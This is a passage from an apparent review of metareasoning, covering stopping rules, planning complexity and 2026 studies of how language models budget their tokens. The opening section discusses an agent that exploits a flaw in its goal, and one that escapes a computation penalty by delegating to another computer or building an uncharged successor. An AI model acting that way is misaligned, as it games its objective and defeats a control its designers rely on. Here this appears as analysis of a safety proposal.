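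In the post's simplest model, strategies come up at random with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and examining each one subtracts *c* from the agent's final result. The agent does best to stop once it finds a score above 1 − √(2*c*), which is the same rule as the bicycle seller's. It is still maximising, but it behaves like a satisficer because its goal includes the deduction for searching. Suppose that one strategy in 1,000 exploits a mistake in the goal and scores almost 1, and that the agent doesn't know this when it sets its threshold.

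| Charge per strategy | Score at which the agent stops | Strategies examined, on average | Chance of choosing the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 0.98 | 48 | 4.8% |
| 0.02 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 0.08 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.25% |

A meter on the chip would also record the time the agent spends deciding how long to think, which each formula in the regress argument left out. The agent would still have to make that decision without knowing how much time it would use in total.

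The agent could avoid the charge by sending the search to another computer, or by building a successor that isn't charged for thinking. The post offers the hope that even a badly designed charge would partly protect against this. The charge still applies while the agent makes its first decision, so the agent will probably settle for some ordinary strategy before it comes across the option of delegating.

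However, this has to work every time. If the chance of choosing to delegate is 0.5% per decision, the chance of doing so at least once is 39% over 100 decisions and 92% over 500. An agent that has escaped the charge goes back to searching as hard as it can. The post acknowledges this, and adds that a partial escape reduces the charge for thinking, which makes further escapes more likely. The model also assumes that strategies come up in random order, but an agent that has learned from experience that delegation is worthwhile might think of it first.

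Closing the loophole is difficult because the penalty would have to cover all the thinking the agent arranges elsewhere, but not all the thinking people will ever do as a result of its actions. A penalty on all computation also applies to carrying out a plan, so it favours plans that are simple to execute, whether or not they are safe. It could lead the agent to switch itself off once further work was no longer worth the penalty. The post's author doesn't expect a straightforward version to work, but thinks the general idea is worth pursuing.

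## Whether reasoning about computation pays for itself in planning

Penalising a program for computation can make it stop sooner, but deciding when to stop also takes computation. Researchers disagree about whether this control can save more computation than it uses. Planning is a good test because a planner looks for a sequence of actions, each of which changes the situation for the next, so it can nearly always make use of more time.

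Suppose a robot's planner searches for 10 seconds before each move, when 4 seconds would have been enough. A controller that detects this in 0.1 seconds saves 5.9 seconds per move, but one that takes 7 seconds makes each move a second slower than having no controller. Sezener (2018), in *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning*, argues that if the planner is good, perfect metareasoning will probably do worse than none, but that some metareasoning can do better than either. Similarly, when training a neural network, many rough adjustments usually achieve more than a few exact ones that each take much longer to compute.

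### Dividing a night's computing between three cities

Conitzer and Sandholm (2003) proved in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* that choosing computations well can itself be a hard problem. In their first example, a newspaper company receives the next day's orders at midnight and needs routes for its trucks in three cities by 5 a.m. It has default routes for each city, which an anytime algorithm can improve. The company must divide five hours of computing among the cities, and it knows exactly how much it would save in each city after any amount of computing time.

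With five hours, the company can save 2.5 units by spending three hours on the first city and two on the second. With six hours, it can save 4 units by spending all six on the third city. The extra hour changes the whole schedule, so the company can't find the best one by adding an hour at a time wherever it helps most.

This scheduling problem is NP-hard, so probably no efficient method finds the best schedule in every case. But the proof relies on very large numbers. If the company divides its night into 300 minutes, it can work out the best schedule for one city, then for two, and so on. For 100 cities this takes about 4.5 million additions, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second. The problem is also easy if each extra minute helps less than the one before. Conitzer and Sandholm point out that real planners often don't follow this pattern, for example because they need time to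 set up before they improve anything.

In the other two problems, the results of thinking are uncertain. Suppose a robot can dig at one of three sites. The first has a one in eight chance of holding gold (worth 5), the second an even chance of silver (worth 3) and the third an even chance of copper (worth 2). Not digging is worth 1. The robot has five units of time for tests. The silver test takes three and the others take two each. The best plan is to test for silver first, then for gold if there is silver and for copper if there isn't. This raises the expected value from 1.5 to about 2.28. The mathematics is the same if the tests are calculations. With many sites, even choosing the first test is NP-hard, and it remains so when each site allows at most one test with two possible results.

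In the last problem, a robot has to identify what is in front of it by asking a limited number of questions. This problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Conitzer and Sandholm say they don't intend these results as an argument against metareasoning. A controller can still be fast if it is allowed to be wrong sometimes.

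### Only polynomially harder

Lin and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in 2015. They proved that deciding optimally when to think is at most polynomially harder than the planning problem itself, meaning that the total work is at most some fixed power of the work of planning.

The proof gives a procedure that runs the planner to the end, records every stage of its work, and pairs each stage with each situation the agent could be in. In each pair, the agent can either think, which moves the planner on by one stage, or take the action the planner currently recommends. Standard methods can solve the resulting problem. If the planner goes through a million stages and the world has 10,000 squares, there are 10 billion pairs.

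Lin and colleagues still call optimal metareasoning "utterly impractical". The procedure starts by running the planner to the end, by which point the agent already has its plan. There may be a better way to set up the metalevel problem, but they could not rule out that every way requires solving the original problem first. The proof also assumes that the agent knows in advance how the planner's work will unfold. Finally, because the metalevel problem takes appreciably longer to solve than the original, the agent would have to decide how to divide its time between the two, which is another metareasoning problem, so the regress returns.

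The two papers are compatible because they start from different assumptions. Conitzer and Sandholm's agent chooses what to think about, so with 30 optional tests it has over a billion sets of tests to choose from. Conitzer and Sandholm measure difficulty against the short list that describes those tests. Lin and colleagues' agent has one planner that works in a fixed order, so it only chooses between running the next step and acting. Lin and colleagues measure difficulty against the planner's running time, which may already be enormous, so metareasoning can be impractical even though it is only polynomially harder than planning.

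The objectives differ too. *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) distinguishes between searching within a fixed budget, searching with a penalty for each computation, and finding an exact answer with as little computation as possible. Conitzer and Sandholm set a budget, while Lin and colleagues impose a penalty. This difference probably matters less, because an agent penalized for each test still has a billion sets to choose from.

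### A quick controller in a windy world

Lin and colleagues then built a controller that estimates how the planner will progress. For each possible move, the planner keeps an upper limit on the cost of reaching the goal, and these limits fall as it computes. The researchers assumed that the next round of computation would lower each limit by no more than the last round did.

Suppose the limit is 50 for going north and 52 for going east, and the last round lowered them by 2 and 10. The controller assumes that the next round will lower both limits by the same fraction of those amounts, with every fraction from zero to one equally likely. East becomes the better choice if the fraction is above a quarter. On average, another round improves the choice by 2.25, so the agent should run one if it costs less than that.

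The tests of the controller used simulated worlds of 100 by 100 squares, where winds push the agent around and both moving and thinking add to its total cost. Each method made 1,000 trips in each condition. The table compares the cost of following a crude starting plan with the cost of the best plan if thinking were free.

| World | Starting plan | Best plan | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent stays put while thinking; price of thinking varies | 1,089 | 103.9 | 10.5 |
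| Agent stays put while thinking; price of moving varies | 767.3 | 68.1 | 11.3 |
| Thinking and moving cost far more at the start | 979 | 113.5 | 8.6 |
| Wind moves the agent while it thinks | 251.4 | 66 | 3.8 |
| The same, with an extra helpful wind | 119.4 | 66 | 1.8 |

In the first two conditions, the controller beat simple rules such as "think for *n* rounds, then act", even when the researchers picked the best *n* afterwards. It did much worse in the fourth, where thinking for one to three rounds at the start was close to optimal. The wind sometimes carried the agent to a square it had never considered. The controller had no record of earlier progress there, so it made the agent think again, and the wind carried the agent further away. Lin and colleagues also tried having the controller look several rounds ahead, but the errors in the guesses accumulated and the results were poor.

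These scores account for the planner's running time but not the controller's. Lin and colleagues kept the controller's running time short by making it grow only in proportion to the number of available moves. The experiment supports the claim that a controller can improve the use of planning time, but it doesn't test whether that improvement outweighs the time the controller itself takes.

### Learning to control the search

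Callaway and colleagues tested their learned controller on planning as well as on the tornado emergency. The agent had to choose a path through a branching tree in which every place hid a gain or a loss of 1. Before setting out, it could uncover any place in exchange for a deduction from its score. A tree three steps high has 15 places, and each can be unknown, a known gain or a known loss, so the agent can be in about 14 million states of knowledge. Adding one more step raises this to about 600 trillion.

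On trees two or three steps high, the learned controller scored 98.4% of the optimum. For taller trees, computing the optimum would have taken well over six hours. Across all heights, up to six steps, the controller averaged 0.392 per step, compared with 0.307 for the myopic rule and −1.74 for uncovering everything. None of these scores included a penalty for the controller's running time.

The time spent choosing simulations did count in the tornado emergency, but even with a generous allowance for it, the manager lost at most one simulation in 24 hours. Callaway and colleagues then made the simulations unrealistically short. The controller often made better decisions than a manager who spread simulations evenly over the cities, even when it had time to run only half as many. Using the controller stopped being worthwhile once running a simulation took much less time than choosing one.

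Wang (2025), in *Dynamic Thinker*, trained a single neural network to decide both where to search and when to stop. The agent chooses from nine items to pack a knapsack with the highest value within a weight limit. Before adding an item, it can explore the results of adding different ones. Every internal step, including the choice of a real move, carries the same small penalty. Because the same network controls the search, the penalty covers the computation used for control. It doesn't cover training, which took 6.4 million real moves.

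Wang compared the agent with versions that always searched for a fixed number of steps. In two variants of the task, a perfect solution earned a bonus of 1 or 2. The table shows scores after subtracting the charge for search.

| Task | Charge per step | Learned stopping | Best fixed search | Search steps per move, learned and fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 0.002 | 0.933 | 0.900 | 3.0 and 9 |
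| Bonus of 1 | 0.002 | 1.899 | 1.839 | 6.9 and 13 |
| Bonus of 1 | 0.008 | 1.212 | 1.600 | 3.8 and 9 |
| Bonus of 2 | 0 | 2.672 | 2.767 | 19.8 and 19 |
| Bonus of 2 | 0.0005 | 2.789 | 2.731 | 9.8 and 19 |

Learned stopping did better when the penalty for computation was moderate and worse at some extreme penalties. The last two rows also show that training can leave an agent with a poor stopping rule even when the objective includes the right penalty. The agent that searched without a penalty could have copied the penalised agent and scored at least as well, but it scored lower.

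An agent that faces the same penalty for every step of computation can still think longer on some problems than on others. In an example from *Learning When to Think* (2026), each step after the first adds nothing on easy problems and a quarter of a point on hard ones, up to the fourth step. With any penalty per step between zero and a quarter of a point, the best policy takes one step on easy problems and four on hard ones. Wang's agent also varied how much it searched. Without a bonus, it learned not to search before the first item and to search more later. With the bonus of 2, it often searched for as long as it could before the first item, when one mistake can make the bonus unattainable.

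### Planning in an unknown world

In Godara and Alemán (2024), *A resource rational account of the explore-exploit dilemma via metareasoning*, the agent has to learn how its world works while planning. It faces two slot machines with unknown chances of paying out, so each pull provides information as well as a possible reward. The agent can also think through one more possible future pull, at a computational cost.

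Brute force could solve the metalevel problem for at most two pulls. The number of states can grow as fast as 2 to the power *T*⁴, where *T* is the number of pulls, which gives 65,536 for two pulls and about 2 × 10²⁴ for three. Godara and Alemán proved that the best policy never performs a computation that leaves the next pull unchanged, and that it stops computing once no further computation could make another machine look better. These results let them solve the problem exactly for up to six pulls and approximately for longer games.

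Their score includes a penalty for each future pull the agent considers, but not for solving the metalevel problem. To apply the stopping rule, their program looks up the exact solution to the slot-machine problem, and an agent that had this solution wouldn't need to deliberate. They wanted to explain human behaviour, and they acknowledge that they weren't trying to beat simpler methods. The model reproduces experimental findings that people under mental strain explore less and repeat their choices more, but this is not evidence that the benefits of metareasoning outweigh the computation it requires.

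### Games and robots that don't wait

Newer studies often replace the artificial penalty for computation with an environment that keeps changing while the agent thinks. Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Time to Think*, describe a "paradox of planning-about-planning", since time spent deciding how long to think also passes in the game. To make that decision quickly, they added a small neural network, called a gate, to a trained game-playing program. The gate chooses how long to search, and running it once takes a tiny fraction of the time a search takes.

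In Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake, the gate sets the search length at one to four frames, with 32 simulated continuations per frame. A four-frame search gives a move based on 128 simulations, but meanwhile the agent makes three quick moves without searching. The amount of search per frame is always the same, so any improvement comes from better timing. The gate outperformed every fixed search length in these three games and in two board games played against the clock.

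The simulated games counted only whole frames of search, so they left out the time the gate took to run. Muppidi and colleagues then ran the game on one chip and the agent on another, and the game kept going whatever the agent was doing. Any delay caused by the gate now counted in the result, and the agent still performed well without retraining. This is better evidence than the earlier experiments gave that the benefits of control can outweigh the time it takes to run, although it again leaves out the computation used to train the gate.

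Magnino, Marino and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robot Metareasoning*, applied a similar idea to robots that carry out one part of a plan while computing the next. A longer computation gives a better plan, but the robot must move for longer without correcting its course. Over 300 navigation trials, the best fixed computation time was five time steps for reaching the goal and one for total reward. A learned policy that adjusted the computation time during the task did better than both. Their formulas have no term for the time the policy takes to choose, but on a physical robot any such delay would affect the outcome.

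*When to Plan* (2026) measures acting and planning in the same units of time. A move takes 1 unit, and planning *k* moves ahead adds α*k*. If α is 0.5, a four-move plan takes 6 units in total, so it is worth making only if it saves more than two unplanned moves. The formula counts no time for choosing between planning and moving.

### A chess program that did better without control

*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports three attempts to make search adaptive while a chess program learned by playing against itself. The first rule stopped a search when no other move seemed able to overtake the leading one, but such rules tended to stop where more search would have helped.

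The next version learned to predict how much search each position needed. It was rated 60 to 100 points below comparable programs trained without adaptive search, a gap at which the stronger program scores about 59–64% against the weaker. The predictions did make the program's choices agree better with those of a deeper search. But the controller was saving computation on each move when the goal was to learn, and the program learned little new from positions where agreement was easy to predict.

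The last version monitored the search as it developed and learned when to stop it. This reduced the amount of search but made training hardly any faster. The games ran at the same time as the neural network updates, so most of the search it cut had filled time that the system would otherwise have spent waiting.

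## Whether language models can predict and ration their own computation

For most of the planners in these experiments, a designer fixed the cost of each step of search in advance. A language model usually isn't given a fixed cost for each problem. It uses test-time compute (the computation a trained model uses while answering) by writing tokens, and nobody knows how many tokens a problem will take until the model has finished. A model therefore must estimate how much computation it will use before it can judge whether that computation is worthwhile.

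Suppose that repairing a program is worth $3 and a coding agent has a 60% chance of succeeding, so an attempt is worth $1.80 on average. If the agent expects to spend $1 but actually spends $2, it will take the job and lose 20 cents on average. An agent that always expects half the true cost still ranks jobs correctly by cost, and its owner can correct the error by doubling its estimates. Doubling doesn't help if the estimates have little to do with the true costs.

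An agent could also know that the repair costs $2 and start it anyway. A better estimate would not help, because the agent is failing to act on the estimate it already has. The regress argument is separate, since it applies even to an agent that estimates perfectly and always acts on its estimates.

### What a coding agent spends

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times on each of 500 software tasks, all problems that users had reported in published programs. The models were Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-Coder. Each model worked in rounds, reading code, editing it and running tests, and reread the whole history of its work in every round.

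Rereading the history each round makes costs grow quickly. If the history starts at 10,000 tokens and each round adds 2,000, twenty rounds use 580,000 tokens of input and forty use 1.96 million, more than three times as many. Companies charge less for text that a model has already read, but when Bai and colleagues broke down the costs of Sonnet 4.5, rereading was still the largest part.

Two runs of the same task could differ by up to 30 times in the tokens they used, though on average the most expensive of a model's four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest. Even a twofold difference rules out an exact forecast before the run, since the same model could cost $1 or $2 on the same task.

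Bai and colleagues ranked each model's four runs of a task by cost and found that accuracy rose a little after the cheapest run and peaked at an intermediate cost. The most expensive runs contained many more repeated views and edits of the same files. Some runs may have become expensive because they had already gone wrong, so these results don't show that an owner could stop every run at a moderate cost without losing anything.

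A programmer's view of how hard a task looks doesn't help much to predict how many tokens it will use either. Experts had estimated how long each repair would take a person. About 7% of the tasks they put at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task they put at over an hour.

### What the agents predicted, and what predicting cost

Bai and colleagues then had each model predict its own token use. The agent could look through the code and run the existing tests, but it had to finish with an estimate instead of a repair. The instructions included one worked example.

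The researchers measured the predictions by their correlation with actual use, which is 1 if the two rise together in a perfect straight line and 0 if they have no linear relation. The highest correlation was 0.39, for the tokens that Sonnet 4.5 wrote. Predictions this good account for about 15% of the variation between tasks, even after correction for a constant bias. All eight models predicted too few tokens, and the shortfall was largest for input tokens, which rereading inflates. Without the worked example, the correlations for Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 fell to between 0.12 and 0.21, and the underestimates got worse.

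For GPT-5.2, predicting the cost of a task cost less than 6% as much as the task itself, and for Sonnet 4.5 it cost 32% as much. For Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, the prediction cost more than twice as much as the task.

An owner could use the predictions to turn down hopeless jobs. If all jobs cost about the same and a prediction costs 6% as much as a job, predicting pays for itself when it saves the owner from at least one hopeless job in every 17. At 32%, it has to save the owner from nearly one in three. At over 200%, it can never pay for itself. The owner of Sonnet 4 would do better to start every job and abandon it once the bill reached the average, like the bettor who started computing a digit of pi and gave up at $30.

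The regress is a practical nuisance here, because the agent has to run to predict how much computation it will use, and nobody knows beforehand how long that run will take.

### Forecasts made during a run

Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *TokenCast*, built a token-use forecaster that sits outside the model. It is an ordinary statistical program, trained on records of earlier runs. After every round, it revises its forecast using facts such as the length of the history, the items left on the agent's to-do list and the number of recent rounds without progress. If the agent opens a 5,000-token file with 30 rounds to go, the forecaster adds 150,000 tokens to its forecast for the rest of the run, because the model will reread the file in each round.

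The researchers collected 11,712 runs by six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They compared their program's estimates with the models' own and with a crude guess, always the median of past runs. The table shows each method's average error, in tokens, for GPT-5.4 on software tasks.

| Time of the forecast | Median of past runs | GPT-5.4's own estimate | TokenCast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the run, for the whole task | 179,000 | 152,000 | 144,000 |
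| During the run, for the rest of the task | 130,000 | 126,000 | 80,000 |

Before the run, the trained forecaster was hardly better than the model. Its error was on average 2% larger than the best alternative's across all six models and four sets of tasks. So the poor predictions that Bai and colleagues found probably don't come only from a lack of self-knowledge. Much of what determines how much computation a run uses seems to be unknowable until the agent starts work.

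During the run, TokenCast's error was on average 28% below that of the best alternative, while GPT-5.4's own estimate was barely better than the median. By then, the record of the run contained useful evidence about how much computation remained, but the model made little use of it. The comparison favours TokenCast because it had learned from similar tasks. On an unfamiliar kind of task, its error during the run was 47% larger than that of the models' own estimates, and it needed 20 practice tasks to reduce its error to 15% below theirs.

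The models' cost estimates were also overconfident. Ouyang and colleagues asked for ranges that would contain the true cost 90% of the time, but the ranges the models gave before a run contained it only 53% of the time. An agent that used these ranges to set aside money would run out far more often than the ranges implied.

TokenCast's forecasts for a software task take about 33 milliseconds in total, while a typical run by GPT-5.4 takes 129 seconds. This overhead is small and known in advance, so an owner can count it as a constant, as the bicycle seller did with the 50 cents for reading each offer. The constant does not include the expense of collecting the earlier runs.

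A model's internal state also contains some information about how much computation an answer will take. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, estimated how much of an answer a model had left to write by applying a simple linear formula to its internal state. When the model wrote "Wait", a common sign that it was about to retract something, the estimate rose by more than 70 tokens on average. This information needn't be self-knowledge, because part of it must be about the question. *Scout Before You Route* (2026) used one small model's internal state to predict the cost of answering a question with other models.

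### Plans made before starting

A model with one budget for several problems has to estimate how much computation each problem needs and compare the estimates. In *TRIAGE*, Al Nazi and Roy Dipta (2026) tested this with 20 models, ten of them both with and without extended reasoning. Each model first solved about 30 problems one at a time, and the researchers recorded which it got right and how many tokens it used. The model then received the same problems as a set, with a budget of half the total tokens it had used. Without seeing its earlier results, it had to choose which problems to attempt, in what order, and how many tokens to allot to each. Every problem was worth one point.

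Al Nazi and Roy Dipta scored the plans against the recorded results, on a scale where a random order would earn 0 and the best possible plan would earn 1. In the strict version of the scoring, a solved problem counted only if the plan had given it at least as many tokens as the model had used on it before. In the lenient version, only the total budget mattered. They also replaced the token figures in each plan while keeping its problems and their order.

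| Tokens for each problem | Average score |
|---|---|
| The model's own figures | −0.57 |
| An equal share of the budget | −0.13 |
| The recorded cost plus 20% | 0.12 |
| No limit except the total budget | 0.21 |

The models allotted tokens so poorly that an equal split would have been much better. Four fifths of the chosen problems got too few tokens, typically about a quarter of what they needed. Using the recorded token counts instead closed 89% of the gap between the strict and lenient scores, so most of that gap came from bad estimates of how many tokens the problems needed.

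With the correct amounts of computation filled in, the plans still scored only 0.12, little better than a random order, because the models had also chosen and ordered the problems badly. The models did have some sense of which problems needed less computation. In sets containing only problems the model had solved, it put the problem that needed less computation first in 61.5% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

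The strict score may be too harsh, since a model given a limit might write a shorter answer. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta therefore had three models retry the problems each had chosen, and told each to stay within its own figures. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 37% of the time, GLM 5.1 16% and Kimi K2.5 6%. All three nevertheless solved more problems than before, which could be due to the instruction or to the second try.

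The budget in these tests covers only the tokens a model uses to solve problems, not those it uses to plan. In a small trial on six sets of problems, the same three models could revise their plans after each problem. Replanning used three times as many tokens as solving, on average. If those tokens had counted towards the same budget, little would have been left for solving the problems.

### An exam with one budget

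In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) let models divide a single budget of reasoning tokens across an exam as they worked. Each model saw the whole exam of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics problems, with the points for each, and could take the problems in any order, skip some and return to others. A good strategy is to favour the problems that earn the most points per token. A 12-point problem that takes 2,000 tokens earns 6 points per thousand tokens, while a 3-point problem that takes 6,000 earns half a point per thousand.

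The seven models followed a simpler policy of starting at the top and working down. The table shows how the number of tokens they used on a problem correlated with three of its features.

| Feature of the problem | 5 problems | 10 problems | 20 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Difficulty | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Points | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

The models put less effort into problems near the end of an exam, and the drop grew as the exams got longer. They put more effort into harder problems, but the extra effort shrank when the budget had to cover more problems. Fan and colleagues take this to mean that a model keeps going once it is in the middle of a hard problem, rather than deciding in advance to put more effort into it.

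The points had almost no effect. A failure to estimate cost can't explain this, because the points were printed next to each problem, and even a student with no idea how long any problem will take should prefer one worth 14 points to one worth 2.

Working in order needs no overhead, and it would do little harm if the early problems were as good as any. Fan and colleagues checked this by having each model attempt every problem separately with a large token allowance. In one set of 10-problem exams, the problems that the models worked on overlapped by 76% with the problems that came first, but by only 59% with those offering the most points per token, the same overlap that chance would give. The models spent about a third of their tokens on problems that the same model had failed even with the large allowance.

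The researchers also rearranged exams for the two strongest models, DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro. The easiest problems in these exams carried the most points, and putting the hard, low-value problems first reduced scores by 16 to 19 percentage points. Only the order changed, so a model could have avoided the loss by doing the easy problems first.

When told to plan, the five smaller models seriously worked on 54% of the problems in 20-problem exams, up from 40% without that instruction. But the correlation between effort and points fell from 0.16 to 0.08, so the extra effort did not go to the problems worth more points.

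Fan and colleagues also compared the exams with separate sessions, in which a model solved each problem alone with an equal share of the tokens. With 20 problems, all seven models did worse in the exam, by 5 percentage points on average. With five problems, scores were 2.6 points higher in the exam, perhaps because a model that uses many tokens on the first few problems at least finishes them. Separate sessions also remove the distraction of the other problems, so bad rationing may not explain the whole loss on the long exams.

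### When to give up

Rationing computation also means abandoning attempts that are unlikely to succeed. In the software tests by Bai and colleagues, every model could solve 230 of the tasks, and none could solve another 100. The models generally used more tokens on the tasks that none could solve. The difference was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 and about two million for Kimi K2.

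*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) compared people with six reasoning models on the same problems. The main test used visual puzzles on a grid. The models tended to write more on the puzzles that took people longer, so both groups responded to difficulty in a roughly similar way, although the correlations were only 0.16 to 0.30.

When attempts at the same puzzle were compared, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, while the models' failed attempts were about 26% longer than their successful ones. Some of the people who failed seem to have given up early, since the quickest quarter of them had typically made 16 changes to the grid, compared with 79 for the slowest quarter. The models' failed attempts contained more words such as "wait" and "actually" than their successful attempts of the same length.

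A test of intuitive reasoning gave a similar result. In a third test, on relations between things, successful attempts were longer than failed ones for both people and models when Wang analysed the two groups separately. That result is less certain because each model made only five to eight mistakes. Each model also tried each problem only once, so the comparison is between different models on the same problem, not between repeated attempts by one model.

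This evidence doesn't prove that people stop at the right moment and models don't. Someone who gives up after a minute might have solved the puzzle in two, and a long attempt that fails may have looked promising throughout. To test whether longer reasoning helps, Wang suggests giving the same model randomly chosen token limits on the same problem. If its accuracy stops rising while its reasoning gets longer, the extra reasoning is wasted.

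A model that writes more than it needs to might be overestimating how much another step will help. Or its training may have rewarded long answers for their own sake, in which case it would keep writing even if it could perfectly predict how much computation the next step would take and how much it would help.

### Stronger models and newer tests

The correlations and scores in these studies describe particular models and not a fixed limit, because many of those models are small or inexpensive and AI companies have since released stronger ones. TRIAGE used Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini, for example, and Fan and colleagues used only Qwen and DeepSeek models. None of the five main studies above covered Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol, both of which appear in *Singularity-Bench* (November 2026), a test of whether agents can build AI systems.

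Newer tests also measure estimating and acting more directly. *BAGEN* (2026) asks agents partway through a task to give a range for the budget they still need, or to answer "impossible". *AgentTime* (2026) tells an agent how long to work, in some cases for hours, and measures whether the agent keeps to that time.

In *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026), agents must choose between cheap and expensive ways of finding an answer. On questions that needed only cheap methods, the Claude Sonnet agent overran its budget 74% of the time and the Gemini agent 99%. GPT-5.4 spent too little. It got only a quarter of those questions right and never used the expensive research tool on the 115 questions that required it. Because it succeeded so rarely, it had the highest cost per success despite having the lowest average cost.

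Stronger models did better in another part of the same benchmark, where agents worked with files and programs. Claude Opus 4.8 had the best result, succeeding on 65% of those tasks, and it beat the smaller Claude Haiku when both ran in the same software. GPT-5.5 likewise beat GPT-5.4 mini.

Even a strong model may not ration reliably when the task changes. *AllocBench* (2026) measures how well agents distribute a limited number of uses of a tool. GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Sol did this almost perfectly in one version of the task and very badly in others, with the same reasoning setting throughout.

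## Whether training or a separate controller improves the use of computation

If a language model allocates its tokens poorly, developers can train it to reason efficiently by default, or they can add a controller, a separate program or series of model calls that decides what to compute next and when to stop. Training takes a lot of computation once but adds little to each answer. A controller may need no training, but it uses computation on every run. A fair comparison would count the computation used by both the training and the controller, but published results rarely include all of it.

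### A reward with a charge for every token

De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, turned the value of computation into a reward for training. If *x* is a question, *y* the right answer and *z* the reasoning that the model writes before answering, the reward is

log P(*y* | *x*, *z*) − log P(*y* | *x*) − γ × (number of tokens in *z*),

where P is the probability that the model gives to the right answer and γ is the charge per token. The first two terms measure how much the reasoning helps. If the model would have answered correctly anyway, they come to almost nothing, and every token of reasoning lowers the reward.

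In each round of training, the model writes four chains of reasoning for every question. The researchers keep the chains whose reward is above the average for that question and train the original model on them. The term log P(*y* | *x*) is the same for all four chains, so it cancels out of this comparison. The filter therefore compares the chains only with each other and does not test whether reasoning is better than answering at once. With γ at 0.1, the setting in the experiments, doubling the probability of the right answer offsets the penalty for only about seven extra tokens, so the filter strongly favours short chains.

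The table shows results for two small Llama models on questions about science, common sense, arithmetic and logic. The accuracy figures are rescaled averages over the four subjects.

| Model | Method | Accuracy | Tokens written per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | No training, worked examples in the prompt | 34.8% | 262 |
| | Trained on chains that reached the right answer | 47.4% | 223 |
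| | Trained with the charge for tokens | 50.1% | 171 |
| 8 billion parameters | No training, worked examples in the prompt | 56.4% | 254 |
| | Trained on chains that reached the right answer | 61.9% | 215 |
| | Trained with the charge for tokens | 63.5% | 146 |

The charge reduced the number of tokens by 23% and 32% compared with the other kind of training. The small gains in accuracy could be due to chance, but there was no sign that accuracy fell on these subjects. On a test covering other subjects, the larger model wrote 28% fewer tokens and scored 36.4% instead of 40.2%, a difference that is also within the margin of error.

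Training with the penalty for computation made the larger model write less on easy and hard questions alike, but only the smaller model became more selective about when to write less. De Sabbata and colleagues called a question easy if the model could answer it without reasoning. After training with the penalty, the smaller model wrote half as much on easy questions as on hard ones, compared with a third less after the other training. The larger model wrote 36% less on easy questions than on hard ones after either kind of training.

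### When the training pays for itself

None of these figures includes the cost of training, but the published settings allow a rough estimate. The five rounds used 1,024, 2,048, 3,072, 4,096 and 4,096 questions, or 14,336 in total. With four chains for each, the model wrote 57,344 chains. If every chain was as long as the untrained 8-billion-parameter model's answers, that comes to about 14.5 million tokens. The trained model writes 107 fewer tokens per question than the untrained one, so the training pays for itself after

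14,500,000 / 107 ≈ 135,000 questions.

This estimate includes the chains that the filter threw away, but not the computation needed to score the chains and adjust the model's weights. If those steps tripled the total computation for training, the break-even point would be about 400,000 questions. The estimate also leaves out the 1,000 tokens of worked examples that the trained model no longer needs in its prompt, which would lower the break-even point. Training a model to save tokens is not worthwhile for a researcher with a few thousand questions, but it probably is for a company with millions of users.

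### Shorter chains that ordinary sampling misses

A reward can only favour short chains that the model writes. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, looked for better chains. In one of their examples, a model reached the right answer after 500 tokens and then wrote another 452. They found such unnecessary steps in more than half of the answers they checked. Some of these steps look wasteful only to somebody who has the answer key, since a model that isn't sure of its answer may have good reason to check it.

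A language model normally writes a single chain of reasoning, picking each token according to its probability. Huang and colleagues instead kept several partial chains going at once, continued those with the highest average probability per token, and stopped when one reached the marker that ends the reasoning. In these chains, the marker ranked first among the possible next tokens as soon as it appeared. They conclude that models implicitly know when to stop and that ordinary sampling hides this. A more cautious reading is that a model's probabilities contain useful information about when to stop, and that comparing whole chains makes it usable.

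On 100 mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter model answered 84% correctly with ordinary sampling and 92% correctly with the search. The chain that the search returned used 2,609 tokens per answer, compared with 3,419 for ordinary sampling. But the search kept four chains going, so it processed about 9,200 tokens per answer, nearly three times as many as ordinary sampling. As a controller, the search would therefore improve accuracy but waste computation.

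The saving comes from using the search during training. For each practice question, the model produces eight answers, two with a version of the search called SAGE and six in the ordinary way. Training then reinforces whatever led to right answers. After training, the model answers without any search. The table compares results on two sets of competition problems for this training and the same training without SAGE.

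| Model and test | Before training | Ordinary training | Training with SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, MATH-500 | 83.2%, 4,882 tokens | 83.6%, 3,907 tokens | 84.8%, 2,915 tokens |
| 1.5 billion parameters, AIME 2025 | 20.9%, 11,669 tokens | 24.1%, 8,263 tokens | 26.5%, 7,479 tokens |
| 8 billion parameters, MATH-500 | 94.4%, 5,640 tokens | 93.6%, 4,470 tokens | 95.0%, 3,015 tokens |
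| 8 billion parameters, AIME 2025 | 67.3%, 18,342 tokens | 66.6%, 13,981 tokens | 66.6%, 10,052 tokens |

The token counts leave out training, but Huang and colleagues report training times. For the smallest model, ordinary training took 27.1 hours and training with SAGE took 30.2 hours. For a developer who was going to train the model anyway, SAGE adds about 11% to the training time and produces answers 9% to 33% shorter than those from ordinary training.

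### Learning which questions to skip

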